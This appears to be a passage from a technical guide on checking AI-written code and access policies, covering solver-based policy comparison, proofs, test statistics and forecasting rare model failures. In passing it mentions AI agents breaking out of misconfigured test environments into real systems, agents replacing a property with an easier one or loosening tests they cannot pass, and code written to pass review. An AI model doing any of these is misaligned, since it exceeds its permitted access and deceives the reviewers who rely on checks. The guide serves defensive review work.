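A simulation must also be isolated from the world it imitates. In 2026, misconfigured test environments let AI agents break into the systems of real organisations, so teams need to check the isolation before they start a test. They can try to reach an outside address from inside the environment and make sure the environment contains no working passwords or payment details.

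## Checking every case with formal analysis

However many simulations a team runs, the next one could still fail. Formal analysis can rule out a failure in every case, but only if the code or policy is simple enough to analyse or someone can find a proof for it.

### What a computer can decide

Alice's door has only eight states, so a computer can check them one by one. An access policy covers far more requests, because the name of a user or file can be almost any text. In *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, Backes, Bolignano and colleagues describe people who tried to list every possible request to a policy and quickly found too many. But Amazon's policy language has no loops, so software can turn a policy into a formula and check all the requests at once.

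Most programming languages do have loops, and no single method can analyse every program written in them. The mathematician Henry Rice proved this in the early 1950s. By Rice's theorem, if a yes-or-no question about what programs do has different answers for different programs, no procedure can answer it correctly for every program.

No checker can determine, for every program, whether it will ever delete a file. If one existed, it could also be used to determine whether any program that doesn't touch files finishes. We would add a final line that deletes a file, and the new program would delete a file exactly when the original finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine whether a program finishes for every program.

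The theorem still leaves reviewers several options:

| Approach | What it can settle | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Use a restricted language | Certain questions about every policy in that language | The language cannot express everything |
| Prove one program correct | One property of that program, for all inputs | Somebody has to find the proof |
| Check every case up to a fixed size | All the small cases | A fault may appear only in larger ones |
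| Let the tool answer "unknown" | The cases it can work out | The reviewer has to deal with the rest |

An analysis can also be possible but slow. Amazon's policy language allows wildcards, which stand for any text. According to Backes and colleagues, wildcards make the problem PSPACE-complete, so no known method is always fast. In practice, the solver is usually fast. Amazon reported in 2018 that 99% of questions about real policies took less than 160 milliseconds.

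### Asking for a request that only the new policy allows

Backes and colleagues compare two policies for the files of a university course. Suppose the first is the old policy and an AI system has just proposed the second.

- **Old policy:** Students may read the exam. Teaching assistants may read the exam and the answers.
- **New policy:** Everybody may read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers.

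The new policy is shorter and still keeps students away from the answers, so a reviewer might approve it. To compare the two, software writes each policy as a formula about a request, where p is the person, a is the action and r is the file:

Old = (a = read ∧ p = student ∧ r = exam) ∨ (a = read ∧ p = assistant ∧ (r = exam ∨ r = answers))

New = (a = read ∧ r is in the folder) ∧ ¬(a = read ∧ p = student ∧ r = answers)

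Each formula is true for the requests that its policy allows. The reviewer then gives a solver the formula New ∧ ¬Old, which is true for requests that the new policy allows and the old one refuses. The solver either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. One possible answer is p = visitor, a = read, r = answers.

This answer is a counterexample to the claim that the new policy gives nobody extra access. To find the cause, the reviewer can follow the request through both policies:

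1. The old policy refuses it, because neither rule mentions visitors.
2. The new policy's first rule allows it, because the answers are in the folder.
3. The exception doesn't apply, because it covers only students.

The new policy therefore puts the exam answers on public view. A student could probably read them by signing out.

One counterexample doesn't show every difference between two versions of a policy. If the reviewer only adds a rule that blocks visitors, the solver could next return a case in which a student reads the class roster. The reviewer should find and correct the rule that caused the counterexample, then rerun the comparison, repeating this until only intended changes remain.

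It is also worth running the comparison in the other direction, since a new policy can take away access that people need. Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025), in *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, use the two results to sort pairs of policies into four groups:

| Requests only the new policy allows | Requests only the old policy allows | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | The policies are equivalent |
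| Some | None | The new policy is more permissive |
| None | Some | The new policy is less permissive |
| Some | Some | Neither policy is simply stricter |

The course policies belong in the second row, because the new policy still allows everything that the old one did.

### Finding mistakes without a written requirement

This kind of comparison is called change-impact analysis. Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues (2005) introduced it for access policies in *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies*, with a tool called Margrave. In their example, a company finds private information on its public website. An administrator quickly changes the policy and the information disappears, but nobody knows what else the change did. Margrave lists every kind of request whose outcome changed. It uses decision diagrams, which compactly store the outcome for every combination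 of conditions, instead of a solver.

In the main example, a university adds teaching assistants to its policy on grades. Assistants should handle only internal grades, but a careless edit gives them the same rights as professors. Margrave reports eight newly allowed cases, four of which involve external grades. An administrator could spot the error even without a written rule about external grades. After the correction, the list contains only cases involving assistants and internal grades.

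This is a behaviour diff, like Zhao and colleagues' displays for household rules. Fisler and colleagues' example suggests that reviewers can recognise an unwanted change they would not have thought to prohibit. The slides *Margrave Query Based Policy Analysis*, which cover a later version of the tool, list "prefer examples to proofs" among its principles.

### Showing people what went wrong

A tool can present a counterexample in several ways, and more detail isn't always better. McCall, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming*, asked 273 smart-home users to repair home-automation rules that the researchers had written. In two of the tasks, a rule was missing. Participants saw one of three kinds of feedback:

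| Feedback | Correct rule, temperature task | Correct rule, window task |
|---|---|---|
| A rule is missing | 62% | 19% |
| A rule is missing, plus the state of the home in which it is needed | 73% | 50% |
| The full sequence of events that leads to that state | 57% | 20% |

People who saw the state did significantly better than both other groups. The full sequence contains the same state, but people may have had trouble finding it. When the fault was in an existing rule, the kind of feedback made no significant difference. For an access policy, a sensible display would first show the request and the rule that allows it, and hide the other details until the reviewer asks for them.

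### Amazon's policy checkers

Backes and colleagues describe Zelkova, the tool that Amazon uses for these comparisons. Some customers had been searching their policies for risky patterns, such as wildcards, but that doesn't show how "allow" and "deny" rules combine, which Zelkova analyses. Amazon says its services call Zelkova many millions of times a day. This shows that the method works at scale, but the figure doesn't measure how many mistakes it helps people avoid.

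Zelkova can also check a first draft, even though there is no older version to compare it with. The reviewer writes a boundary policy, which allows the most access that would be acceptable, and the solver looks for a request that the draft allows and the boundary refuses. Suppose a hospital wants only the assigned nurse to read a patient's record, but a model's draft lets every nurse read it. If the boundary policy allows only the assigned nurse, the solver would return a request from a nurse who isn't assigned to that patient.

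Many customers wouldn't know what boundary to write. *Access Control Verification for Everyone* describes how another Amazon service, IAM Access Analyzer, instead derives security properties from the existing policy and lets the customer confirm which ones are intentional. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* describes the service's engine, which reduces a complicated policy to a short list of statements about who has access. Customers then only have to recognise a mistake, although they could still approve an unfamiliar statement without investigating it.

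Some checks depend on how people choose to define a term. Amazon lets customers block public access with one click, so it needs an exact definition of "public". *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) explains that a normal policy should mention only a limited number of trusted accounts, networks or users, and that Amazon treats broader access as public. Internet addresses complicate this definition because an office network might have 65,536 of them, and a policy that trusts the office could look public if the tool counted each address as a separate trusted party.

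Cedar, the language of the shop's refund policy, also has no loops, and its developers designed it for this kind of analysis. Suppose a model rewrites the policy and changes "less than $500" to "up to $500". A solver that compares the two versions would find that they differ for a refund of exactly $500, a case a tester might never try.

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks apply formal analysis to a chatbot's answers. A language model reads a document, such as a staff handbook, and drafts variables and logical rules from it. A person reviews and corrects the rules. When the chatbot answers a question, a model translates the answer into the same variables, and a solver checks whether it agrees with the rules.

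The solver's part is mathematical, but both translations can be wrong. If the handbook grants leave "after a year", the draft might require at least twelve months or more than twelve months. Whoever reviews the rules has to notice the difference, and people often misread formulas. Testing the rules on questions with known answers would help, especially questions about an employee who reaches twelve months today.

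### How permissive model-written policies are

A solver can also measure how far a model-written policy departs from the intended one. Permissiveness is the number of requests that a policy allows. To compare two policies, software counts the requests that each allows and the other refuses. If the course has three files and three kinds of reader, there are nine possible requests to read a file:

| Reader | Exam | Answers | Class roster |
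|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Both policies allow it | Neither allows it | Only the new policy allows it |
| Teaching assistant | Both policies allow it | Both policies allow it | Only the new policy allows it |
| Visitor | Only the new policy allows it | Only the new policy allows it | Only the new policy allows it |

The old policy allows three requests and the new one allows eight, so the new one adds five. This count measures how much access a policy adds but not how dangerous that access is. A visitor who reads the exam answers does more harm than an assistant who reads the roster, but both requests count the same.

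Vatsa and colleagues used this method to test GPT-4, now an old model. They first gave it 100 lists of requests to allow or refuse, with 35 to 180 requests in each. The policies it wrote handled an average of 83.82% of the listed requests correctly. That means about 16 mistakes in a list of 100 requests, and the average doesn't show how many of those mistakes allowed a request that should have been refused.

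They then had a software engineer describe 47 existing policies loosely in English, and GPT-4 wrote a new policy from each description. Most of the new policies allowed some requests that the original refused and refused others that it allowed. When the engineer instead described each policy in a fixed format, with separate fields for the user, the action and the resource, most of the results were more precise.

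The original policies are an imperfect standard. Forty of the 47 came from online forums where people had posted them to get feedback or help with a problem, so some may have contained mistakes. If an original contained a mistake, a model that wrote what the owner intended would have scored badly.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy used tests instead of a solver. A single prompt returned policy code for only 77 of the 372 statements, and much of their structured method's lead over it came from the rest. On those 77, the single prompt passed 74.0% of the time and the structured method 90.9%. Their figures on particular security mistakes come from very small groups. For example, they report that 62.5% of prohibitions lost their active rule, which was five out of eight.

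A solver could compare each generated policy with a trusted one and find a dropped condition that the tests missed, but somebody would first have to write the trusted policy.

### Strict rules and preferences

Many requirements are too vague for a solver. A family can insist that the children wear life jackets near water, but no formula captures a "relaxing pace". Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *U-Define*, treat these two kinds of requirement differently in a tool for making plans with a language model. The plans are for people and not for machines, but they raise the same problem of checking what a model wrote. The tool works like this:

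1. The user writes each requirement in English and marks it as hard, meaning that the plan must never break it, or soft, meaning that it is a preference.
2. A model translates the hard requirements into temporal logic and back into English. The user accepts or deletes each one.
3. GPT-4 writes three plans and converts each into a formal model.
4. A model checker, which is software that explores every state of such a model, lists the hard requirements that each plan breaks.
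5. For the soft requirements, GPT-4 acts as a judge and gives each plan up to five stars, with an explanation.

Twelve people planned a holiday, a wedding or a dinner party. Each tried four versions of the tool in random order: one with hard and soft requirements, one with only soft, one with only hard, and one with neither. They rated the version with both as significantly more useful and satisfying than the version with only hard requirements or the version with neither.

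The full version did not score significantly higher than the one with only soft requirements, although people needed fewer rounds of corrections with it. The study therefore offers little evidence that adding mathematical checks to the judge's opinions made people feel better served. With 12 participants, it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Lee and colleagues also measured what people thought of the plans, not how many requirements the finished plans broke.

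Each formal check took about three minutes, which discouraged people from trying changes. Six of the 12 participants were frustrated when the tool mistranslated a hard requirement or missed a violation. They tolerated similar failures with soft requirements because they had not expected a guarantee. One participant saw a five-star rating on a plan that broke hard requirements.

Six professionals, including an accountant and a construction manager, then tried the tool on planning tasks from their own work. Many of their requirements were about numbers or dates, such as a budget of $3,500, and the tool's logic could not express them. The tool also took "one year" to mean twelve months when a university manager meant a nine-month academic year. Lee and colleagues recommend that such tools show which parts of a requirement the checker has proved and which it has not.

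The researchers report 83.12% accuracy for the translation into logic. This figure measures how closely the text of each formula matched one they had written, not the share of requirements translated correctly. One participant required that the cook get a snack while cooking, but the translation required only that the cook get a snack at some point, so a snack after dinner would satisfy it.

Limiting the language model to understanding requests may be safer. *A Natural Language Copilot* describes an assistant that works this way and leaves all reasoning about plans to a conventional planner. Users solved all 12 planning tasks with it in about 16 minutes, compared with an average of 9.5 tasks in about 45 minutes with the original tool. These results don't show whether users would notice a mistranslated request.

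### Programs that come with a proof

A proof can cover every input to a program, even when there are infinitely many. For example, three example tests missed a mistake in the shop's function for splitting refunds into batches. A proof would need to show that joining the batches always gives back the original list if the batch size is at least one.

The usual method is to find a loop invariant, which is a statement that stays true each time the program goes round a loop. Here the invariant is that the batches made so far, joined together, contain exactly the refunds up to the current position. The proof has three steps:

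1. **Before the loop:** There are no batches and the position is zero, so the statement is true.
2. **Each time round:** The program adds the next batch and moves forward by the batch size. If the statement was true before, it is still true.
3. **At the end:** The loop stops only when the position has reached the end of the list, so the batches contain every refund.

The faulty version fails at the third step because its "- 1" lets the loop stop one position early, when a single refund may remain. The reviewer can locate the mistake from the failed step, without anyone having to think of a test that would expose it.

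A bounded check would also find this mistake. A computer could try all 20 combinations of list lengths from zero to four and batch sizes from one to four, and a list of one refund would fail. But a function that went wrong only with more than 1,000 refunds would pass all 20 cases.

Proofs used to require a specialist, but a language model can now draft the program, the invariant and the proof together. In languages such as Lean and Dafny, separate software checks every step of the proof. The reviewer doesn't have to trust the model's reasoning, because a gap makes the check fail, and the model can then try again.

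The reviewer still has to read the property, because an agent that cannot prove the original may replace it with an easier one, just as it might loosen a test it cannot pass. These languages also let authors mark a statement as assumed instead of proved. A reviewer should therefore write the property before the agent starts, keep it in a file the agent cannot edit, and search the finished proof for assumptions.

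### When the property is wrong or empty

A valid proof offers no protection if it proves the wrong property. As in Lahiri's example about duplicates, a program that always returns an empty list may meet an incomplete specification, and a proof would show only that the program meets that specification.

Ordinary users often state the wrong property. McCall and colleagues also asked 174 smart-home users to complete property templates for three goals. Overall, 74% got the property right for keeping the windows closed when it rains, but only 28% did for keeping a room cool at night. Nobody who used the template "Whenever … make sure that …" for the cool room got it right, although many participants in a separate task found that wording the most natural.

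A property can also be true because it never applies. Suppose the shop wants a manager to approve every refund above $1,000. The refund policy satisfies this requirement because it refuses all refunds of $500 or more. The proof doesn't show whether the approval step works, and if somebody later raises the limit, large refunds may go out without approval. Misspelled names cause the same problem. If a rule misspells the name of the action it forbids, a plan can include that action and still satisfy the rule.

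Reviewers can test for this by using the solver to search for an example of the situation the property describes, here an allowed refund above $1,000. If none exists, the property holds only because that situation never occurs. They can also apply mutation testing, which means deliberately breaking part of the artefact and rerunning the proof. If the proof still succeeds, it doesn't depend on that part.

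### When the model leaves something out

Every proof about code or a policy depends on assumptions about the world around it. Fisler and colleagues wanted to show that nobody can both assign and receive external grades under a university's policy. Their tool, Margrave, found a counterexample in which one person was both a professor and a student. The proof succeeded once they added the assumption that nobody has both roles. If the university's records allow somebody to have both, the proof doesn't apply to that person. The problem returned when the policy let professors' families take courses, because a professor married to another professor could then enrol as family.

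Some counterexamples describe situations that can't happen, and a reviewer who never rules them out will waste time. But each assumption used to rule them out should have an owner who can explain what makes it true.

Amazon had a similar problem when it tried to combine the results of separate Zelkova checks. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user role called Ace that requests a file in another account's photo store. The store's policy trusts Ace's whole account but doesn't mention Ace, and Ace's own policy allows the access. A check of the store's policy for Ace alone gives "no", so a reviewer who required a "yes" from both policies would wrongly conclude that Ace cannot open the file. Ace can open it because its account passes the permission on.

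Barnett and colleagues built a model that includes this kind of delegation. They compared its decisions with those of the real authorization software and of a separate program they wrote from Amazon's documentation. Some unusual cases led Amazon to correct or improve the documentation. A proof about the model could not have revealed differences among the three, so formal analysis also needs ordinary tests to connect it to the real system.

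Analyzing each request separately also misses harm that builds up, such as the shop's forty refunds of $499. To catch this, the model has to include how much the agent has already paid out. *Specifying and Reasoning about Dynamic Access-Control Policies* (Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi, 2006) showed that a computer can decide several useful questions about policies whose environment changes like this.

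### When something else runs

The version that runs may differ from the version someone checked. For example, a proof about Habib and colleagues' completed templates would not have covered what users could actually do, because the enforcement software could not check conditions. U-Define checks a translation of each plan, and in one recipe the translation turned "dice tomatoes and basil" into a mixing step instead of a chopping step. The checker could therefore approve a plan that breaks a rule about chopping.

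In a simpler version of this failure, somebody edits the policy after the check. Teams can prevent this by running the analysis on the exact file they will deploy and blocking the deployment if the file changes afterwards. Keeping old counterexamples also helps. Once the course policy is live, an administrator can sign out, try to open the exam answers and confirm that the system refuses.

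## What can be said about behaviours nobody inspected

A reviewer usually has to decide without seeing most of the artefact's behaviour, because formal analysis can settle only some questions about some artefacts. The simulated home in Zhang and colleagues' debugging study had 162 devices. If each could only be on or off, the home would have 2^162 possible states, or about 6 × 10^48. A computer that checked a billion states a second would need around 2 × 10^32 years to check them all.

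A huge number of states can sometimes be reduced to a manageable number. Zhao and colleagues' software did this by ignoring devices that the rules don't mention. But an AI agent or learned controller may respond to almost any detail of its situation, so a reviewer can't safely ignore most states.

### The rule of three

Suppose a program passes n trials in a row, and its true failure rate is p. The chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with this result, set the chance to 5%:

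(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials with no failures, and the approximation is known as the rule of three.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with 10,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
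| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 0.1, or one every ten days |

The bound means that a program failing 1% of the time would pass all 300 trials only about one time in 20. It is not an estimate of the failure rate, which may be far lower or even zero. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Medicine uses the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it for judging surgeons' reports that a complication has never happened, provided the reports cover more than 30 patients.

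### When the bound is wrong

The trials have to reflect the artefact's operational profile, which is how often each kind of situation will occur in real use. Suppose a program for a smart lock fails on 10% of requests at night and never during the day. If only six of its 300 trials happen at night, it has a 53% chance of passing them all. In a household that makes 40% of its requests at night, the program would fail 4% of the time, which is four times the supposed limit of 1%.

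Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warn in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the same software can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one user's environment to the other's. Boundary tests don't follow the operational profile, so a reviewer shouldn't count them towards n.

The trials must also be independent. Running a program 300 times on one input may reveal nothing about any other input. If 300 requests come from only three households, and the program either always works or always fails in a given household, the requests amount to three trials. Three trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%.

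An assessor who doubts that the trials are independent can include that doubt in the calculation. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows how to work out how much the doubt reduces confidence in the system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers trials whose results are positively or negatively correlated.

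The test oracle, the person or program that judges each trial, also has to be correct. If it detects only half of the failures, 300 apparently clean trials allow a failure rate of up to 2% instead of 1%. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that faster computers have made very long test runs feasible, so doubts about the oracle and the test equipment may now limit confidence more than the number of tests does. No person can judge 300,000 outputs, and an automatic oracle may make the same mistake on all of them.

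### A regenerated program starts again

The trials must be run on the version that will be deployed. Even a small repair weakens the earlier evidence, because it may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair could do, and that confidence in a repair comes from running the repaired software for a long time without a failure.

A reviewer can read a small repair and see that the rest of the program is unchanged, but when a model regenerates a program from the same prompt, every line may be different. The earlier trials provide little direct evidence about the new program, although they are still weak evidence about the model and the prompt. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this kind of evidence. If a method has succeeded in all n attempts, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n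 + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good programs, that is 11/12, so the next one has about an 8% chance of failing. The formula also assumes that the new task is similar to the old ones.

The team can run all the trials again on the new version, which takes little work if a computer can judge the results. The team could also use formal analysis to show that the two versions behave identically, as Alice's Programs B and C do, in which case the old evidence still applies.

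Regenerating a program until one version passes can make the passing result misleading. Suppose a model writes 20 programs that each fail 1% of the time, with unrelated faults. Each has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials in a test, so there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. A team that kept only that program might believe it had shown a failure rate below 1%. It should test the chosen program on new trials that played no part in the choice.

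An artefact can also change without anyone editing it. If a moderation rule relies on a language model that another company runs, an update to that model creates a new version of the rule, and trials of the old version may no longer apply.

### How long it takes to show a very low failure rate

Aircraft and nuclear plants need much lower failure rates than a shop does. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers systems that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second receives 360,000 in that time, so to meet this limit it could fail on only about one input in 360 trillion.

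A program that only just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. To show by the rule of three that the program meets the requirement, a team would need about three times as much testing without a failure.

Fixing bugs during testing doesn't solve this. One program that Butler and Finelli examined failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, it would need 23 fixes to reach the required rate, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

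Littlewood and Strigini describe the same diminishing returns in testing a command-and-control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, and the remaining ones are harder to find. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

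They also calculated that if a program has run for T hours without failing, and the observer had no earlier opinion about it, it has a T/(T + t) chance of running for another t hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 91% chance of lasting another 100 hours, a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000.

Testing can still serve more modest goals. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test, would need only 16 days of testing to meet their one-in-a-billion requirement. Real-time systems are rarely like that, but many access policies and short functions are quick to test. Running 300,000 trials at a tenth of a second each takes just over eight hours.

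The failure rate a team can demonstrate by testing depends on the system, the evidence the team can collect and how confident it needs to be, so there is no single rate below which testing becomes useless. Littlewood and Strigini say in their 2011 article that they never proposed such a limit, though other writers often credit them with one of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing while accepting that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

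### Evidence from outside the tests

A team may have good reasons to trust a program before testing it, such as a proof or a long record with similar software. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such evidence helps but doubt that it is enough. There is no agreed way to measure how similar two programs are, and a proof may contain an error or rest on a wrong description of the world.

In 2011 they put more weight on the probability of perfection, the chance that software has no faults at all. A proof is better evidence for this than for any particular failure rate. Suppose a team is 90% confident that a program is perfect, but has no idea how often it would fail if it were not. The program then passes 3,000 independent trials. The trials would probably have revealed any fault that caused frequent failures, and a fault that very rarely causes failures probably won't affect the next run. The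 worst case is an intermediate failure rate of about 1 in 2,900, for which the chance that the next run fails is about 1 in 76,000. Without the team's earlier confidence, the formula for clean running would give about 1 in 3,000.

The benefit depends on whether the 90% is justified. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) extend this worst-case approach. They consider a collection of possible starting beliefs and find the one that gives the least favourable prediction, so the assessor doesn't have to defend a single exact belief.

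A simpler design can leave less to prove. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers should design critical systems with few interacting parts, so that proofs and reliability calculations remain manageable. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety functions in small, separate subsystems. They cite a British nuclear guideline that doesn't allow anyone to assume safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so the plant needs other protection as well. For the shop, a small gateway that limits the total refunded each day would be much easier to check than the agent that requests the refunds.

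Adding a second program that does the same job helps less than it would if failures were independent, because both programs can fail on the same hard inputs. Suppose two models each write a version that fails once in 1,000 inputs, and the system goes wrong only if both fail. With independent failures, this would happen once in a million inputs. But if all the failures fall on the hardest 1% of inputs, where each version independently fails one time in ten, both will fail once in 10,000 inputs (1% × 10% × 10%). That is 100 times as often, even though neither model copied the other. Littlewood and Strigini report that experiments with separately written versions found some improvement, but much less than independence would give.

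Another shortcut in simulation is importance sampling, which makes rare conditions more common and then corrects the estimate. If a sensor fails in one real run out of 10,000, a team can make it fail in one simulated run out of ten and count each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. The correction requires knowing the real failure rate. If the sensor actually fails once in 1,000 runs, the estimate of these crashes will be ten times too low. Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues (2023) note in *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* that a poor choice of which conditions to exaggerate can make the estimate less certain than ordinary sampling would. They developed a different sampling method for estimating how often a robot will fail, but it also requires the team to know how likely each disturbance is.

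### Eleven tests for 162 devices

Combinatorial testing has a different aim, which is to include every small combination of settings at least once. The 162 devices form 13,041 pairs. Each pair has four combinations of on and off, which makes 52,164 combinations altogether. Eleven tests are enough to cover them all:

1. In test 1, turn every device off.
2. For the other ten tests, give each device a different pattern that turns it on in exactly six tests.

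There are 210 ways to choose six tests out of ten, enough to give each of the 162 devices a different pattern. Any two devices are both off in test 1. They are both on in at least one other test, because any two sets of six tests chosen from ten must overlap. Since their patterns differ, each device is also on in some test in which the other is off.

N tests can cover every pair for at most C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉) two-state devices, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n and the brackets mean rounding up. Ten tests can cover at most C(9, 5) = 126 devices, so 11 is the minimum for 162.

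But a mistake may depend on three conditions at once. These four tests of Alice's front door, which is locked at the start of each, cover every pair of conditions:

| Alice | Time | Does somebody try to unlock the door? | What Program A does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | Day | Yes | Lets it unlock, correctly |
| Awake | Night | No | Keeps it locked, correctly |
| Asleep | Day | No | Keeps it locked, correctly |
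| Asleep | Night | Yes | Keeps it locked, correctly |

Program A passes all four tests despite its two faults, because nobody tries the lock while Alice is awake at night or asleep during the day. Reversing every answer in the third column gives four other tests that also cover every pair, and these expose both faults. A report that the tests cover every pair would be true of both sets.

The 162 devices have about 5.6 million combinations of three settings, and the 11 tests aren't guaranteed to cover them all. The tests also ignore the order of events and assume that each device has only two settings, though a thermostat has more. Each test sets the whole house at once, so somebody still has to work out what all 162 devices should do next. Because the tests don't follow the operational profile, passing them gives no bound on how often the rules will fail in real use.

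### What a coverage percentage leaves out

Programmers often report how much of a program their tests have run. Line coverage is the share of lines that ran at least once. Branch coverage is the share of branches that were taken at least once, where a branch is one possible outcome of a decision in the code, such as entering a loop or leaving it.

The three example tests for the shop's faulty refund function reach 100% on both measures but miss the fault, because none of them runs the faulty line with a list that reveals it. Low coverage is still a useful warning, because no test has checked what an unexecuted line does.

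A stricter measure, called MC/DC, requires tests in which each condition in a decision changes the outcome by itself. The aviation standard DO-178B requires it for the most critical software. Rule 3 of Program A locks the door again if Alice is asleep and it is night. To satisfy MC/DC, a tester would try to unlock the door while she is asleep at night, asleep by day and awake at night. The last two tests expose both of Program A's faults if the tester compares the results with what Alice asked for.

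Even this measure covers only the conditions that are in the program, so complete coverage wouldn't reveal that the shop's refund policy lacks a limit on the total refunded.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a smaller sample

The rule of three counts only whether each trial passed. A language model can give different answers to the same request, so a tester can also measure how close each request came to causing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to predict failures that haven't happened yet:

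1. Collect between 100 and 1,000 requests of the kind the model will receive.
2. For each request, estimate p, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. The tester can sample many answers, or sometimes calculate p directly from the model's own probabilities for each word.
3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line log(1/n) = aψ + b, where ψ is the score that one request in n exceeds.
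5. Extend the line to the number of requests expected after release.

Here is an invented example, simplified to two measured points:

| Number of requests | Probability for the riskiest request | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 12.9% | Forecast |

A small test might show no failures at all, while the forecast warns that a much riskier request is likely to arrive after release.

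Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on the company's models, which are now old. In one set of experiments, they forecast the probability for the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, this rose to 86%. The average error across the experiments was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off.

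Forecasts that are too low are the most dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A developer who receives a forecast of 1% should therefore allow for a true figure of 10% or more.

Even when the riskiest request is unlikely to produce a dangerous answer, many requests together can be likely to produce at least one. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk. When they started from 1,000 requests, their average error was equivalent to a factor of about 20.

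"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" checked forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many requests as had been tested, and always for requests of the same kind. A model with millions of users may need a forecast that covers more requests, and people who want dangerous answers will change their requests when the first ones fail. The method also doesn't transfer easily to ordinary generated code, because a program that always gives the same output for the same input either fails on that input or doesn't, which leaves no probability between zero and one to measure.

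Later work has looked for examples of rare behaviour instead of forecasting its rate. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of producing realistic transcripts in which a model misbehaves, so that developers can study them before release. None of the earlier training methods it tested beat a simple baseline, which samples the model repeatedly, keeps the transcripts in which it misbehaves, and trains a copy of the model on them. If a behaviour occurs once in a million transcripts, the baseline needs about a million samples to find each example.

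All these estimates, from the rule of three to the forecasts, assume honest mistakes and do not hold for code written to pass review.

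## Deciding whether to approve, limit or reject

Even after careful checks, a reviewer who approves an artefact accepts some risk from behaviour that nobody has seen. Whether to accept that risk depends on how much harm a failure could do, whether the harm is reversible, how many cases remain unseen and how soon someone would notice the failure.

Reviewers can easily overlook how long a fault will go unnoticed. Suppose a shop's refund code runs 10,000 times a day and has passed 3,000 independent trials without a failure, which still allows up to about ten failures a day. If customers complain the same day, the shop has up to about ten mistakes to correct. If the fault only shows up in the monthly accounts, it could have 300. Comparing refunds requested with refunds paid every evening would keep the number near ten. Getting the same reduction from testing alone would take 90,000 trials without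 a failure.

In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani also considers how long the code will be in use and how many people need to understand it. A prototype that one person may rewrite next week needs less review than code that a team will maintain for years.

### Four decisions

The recommendations in this table are the author's own reasoning, and no study has tested them.

| Artefact | Possible harm | Checks before it runs | Reason |
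|---|---|---|---|
| One-off script that averages a column of survey data | A wrong figure goes into a report | Run it on a copy of the data, and work out the answer by hand for a few rows | It runs once on one file, so the reviewer can check the only output that matters. A wrong average produces no error message, so nobody may notice it later. |
| Home rule that locks Alice's front door | The rule locks somebody out or leaves the door unlocked | Look at every situation in which the rule changes what happens, ask everyone who lives there, and keep a key | The door has only eight states, so software can check them all. Nobody can undo a burglary. |
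| Access policy for patients' records | Strangers read private records | Have a solver look for requests that the draft allows and a boundary policy refuses, then run the policy in log-only mode | Nobody can take back a leak, and testers cannot try every request. |
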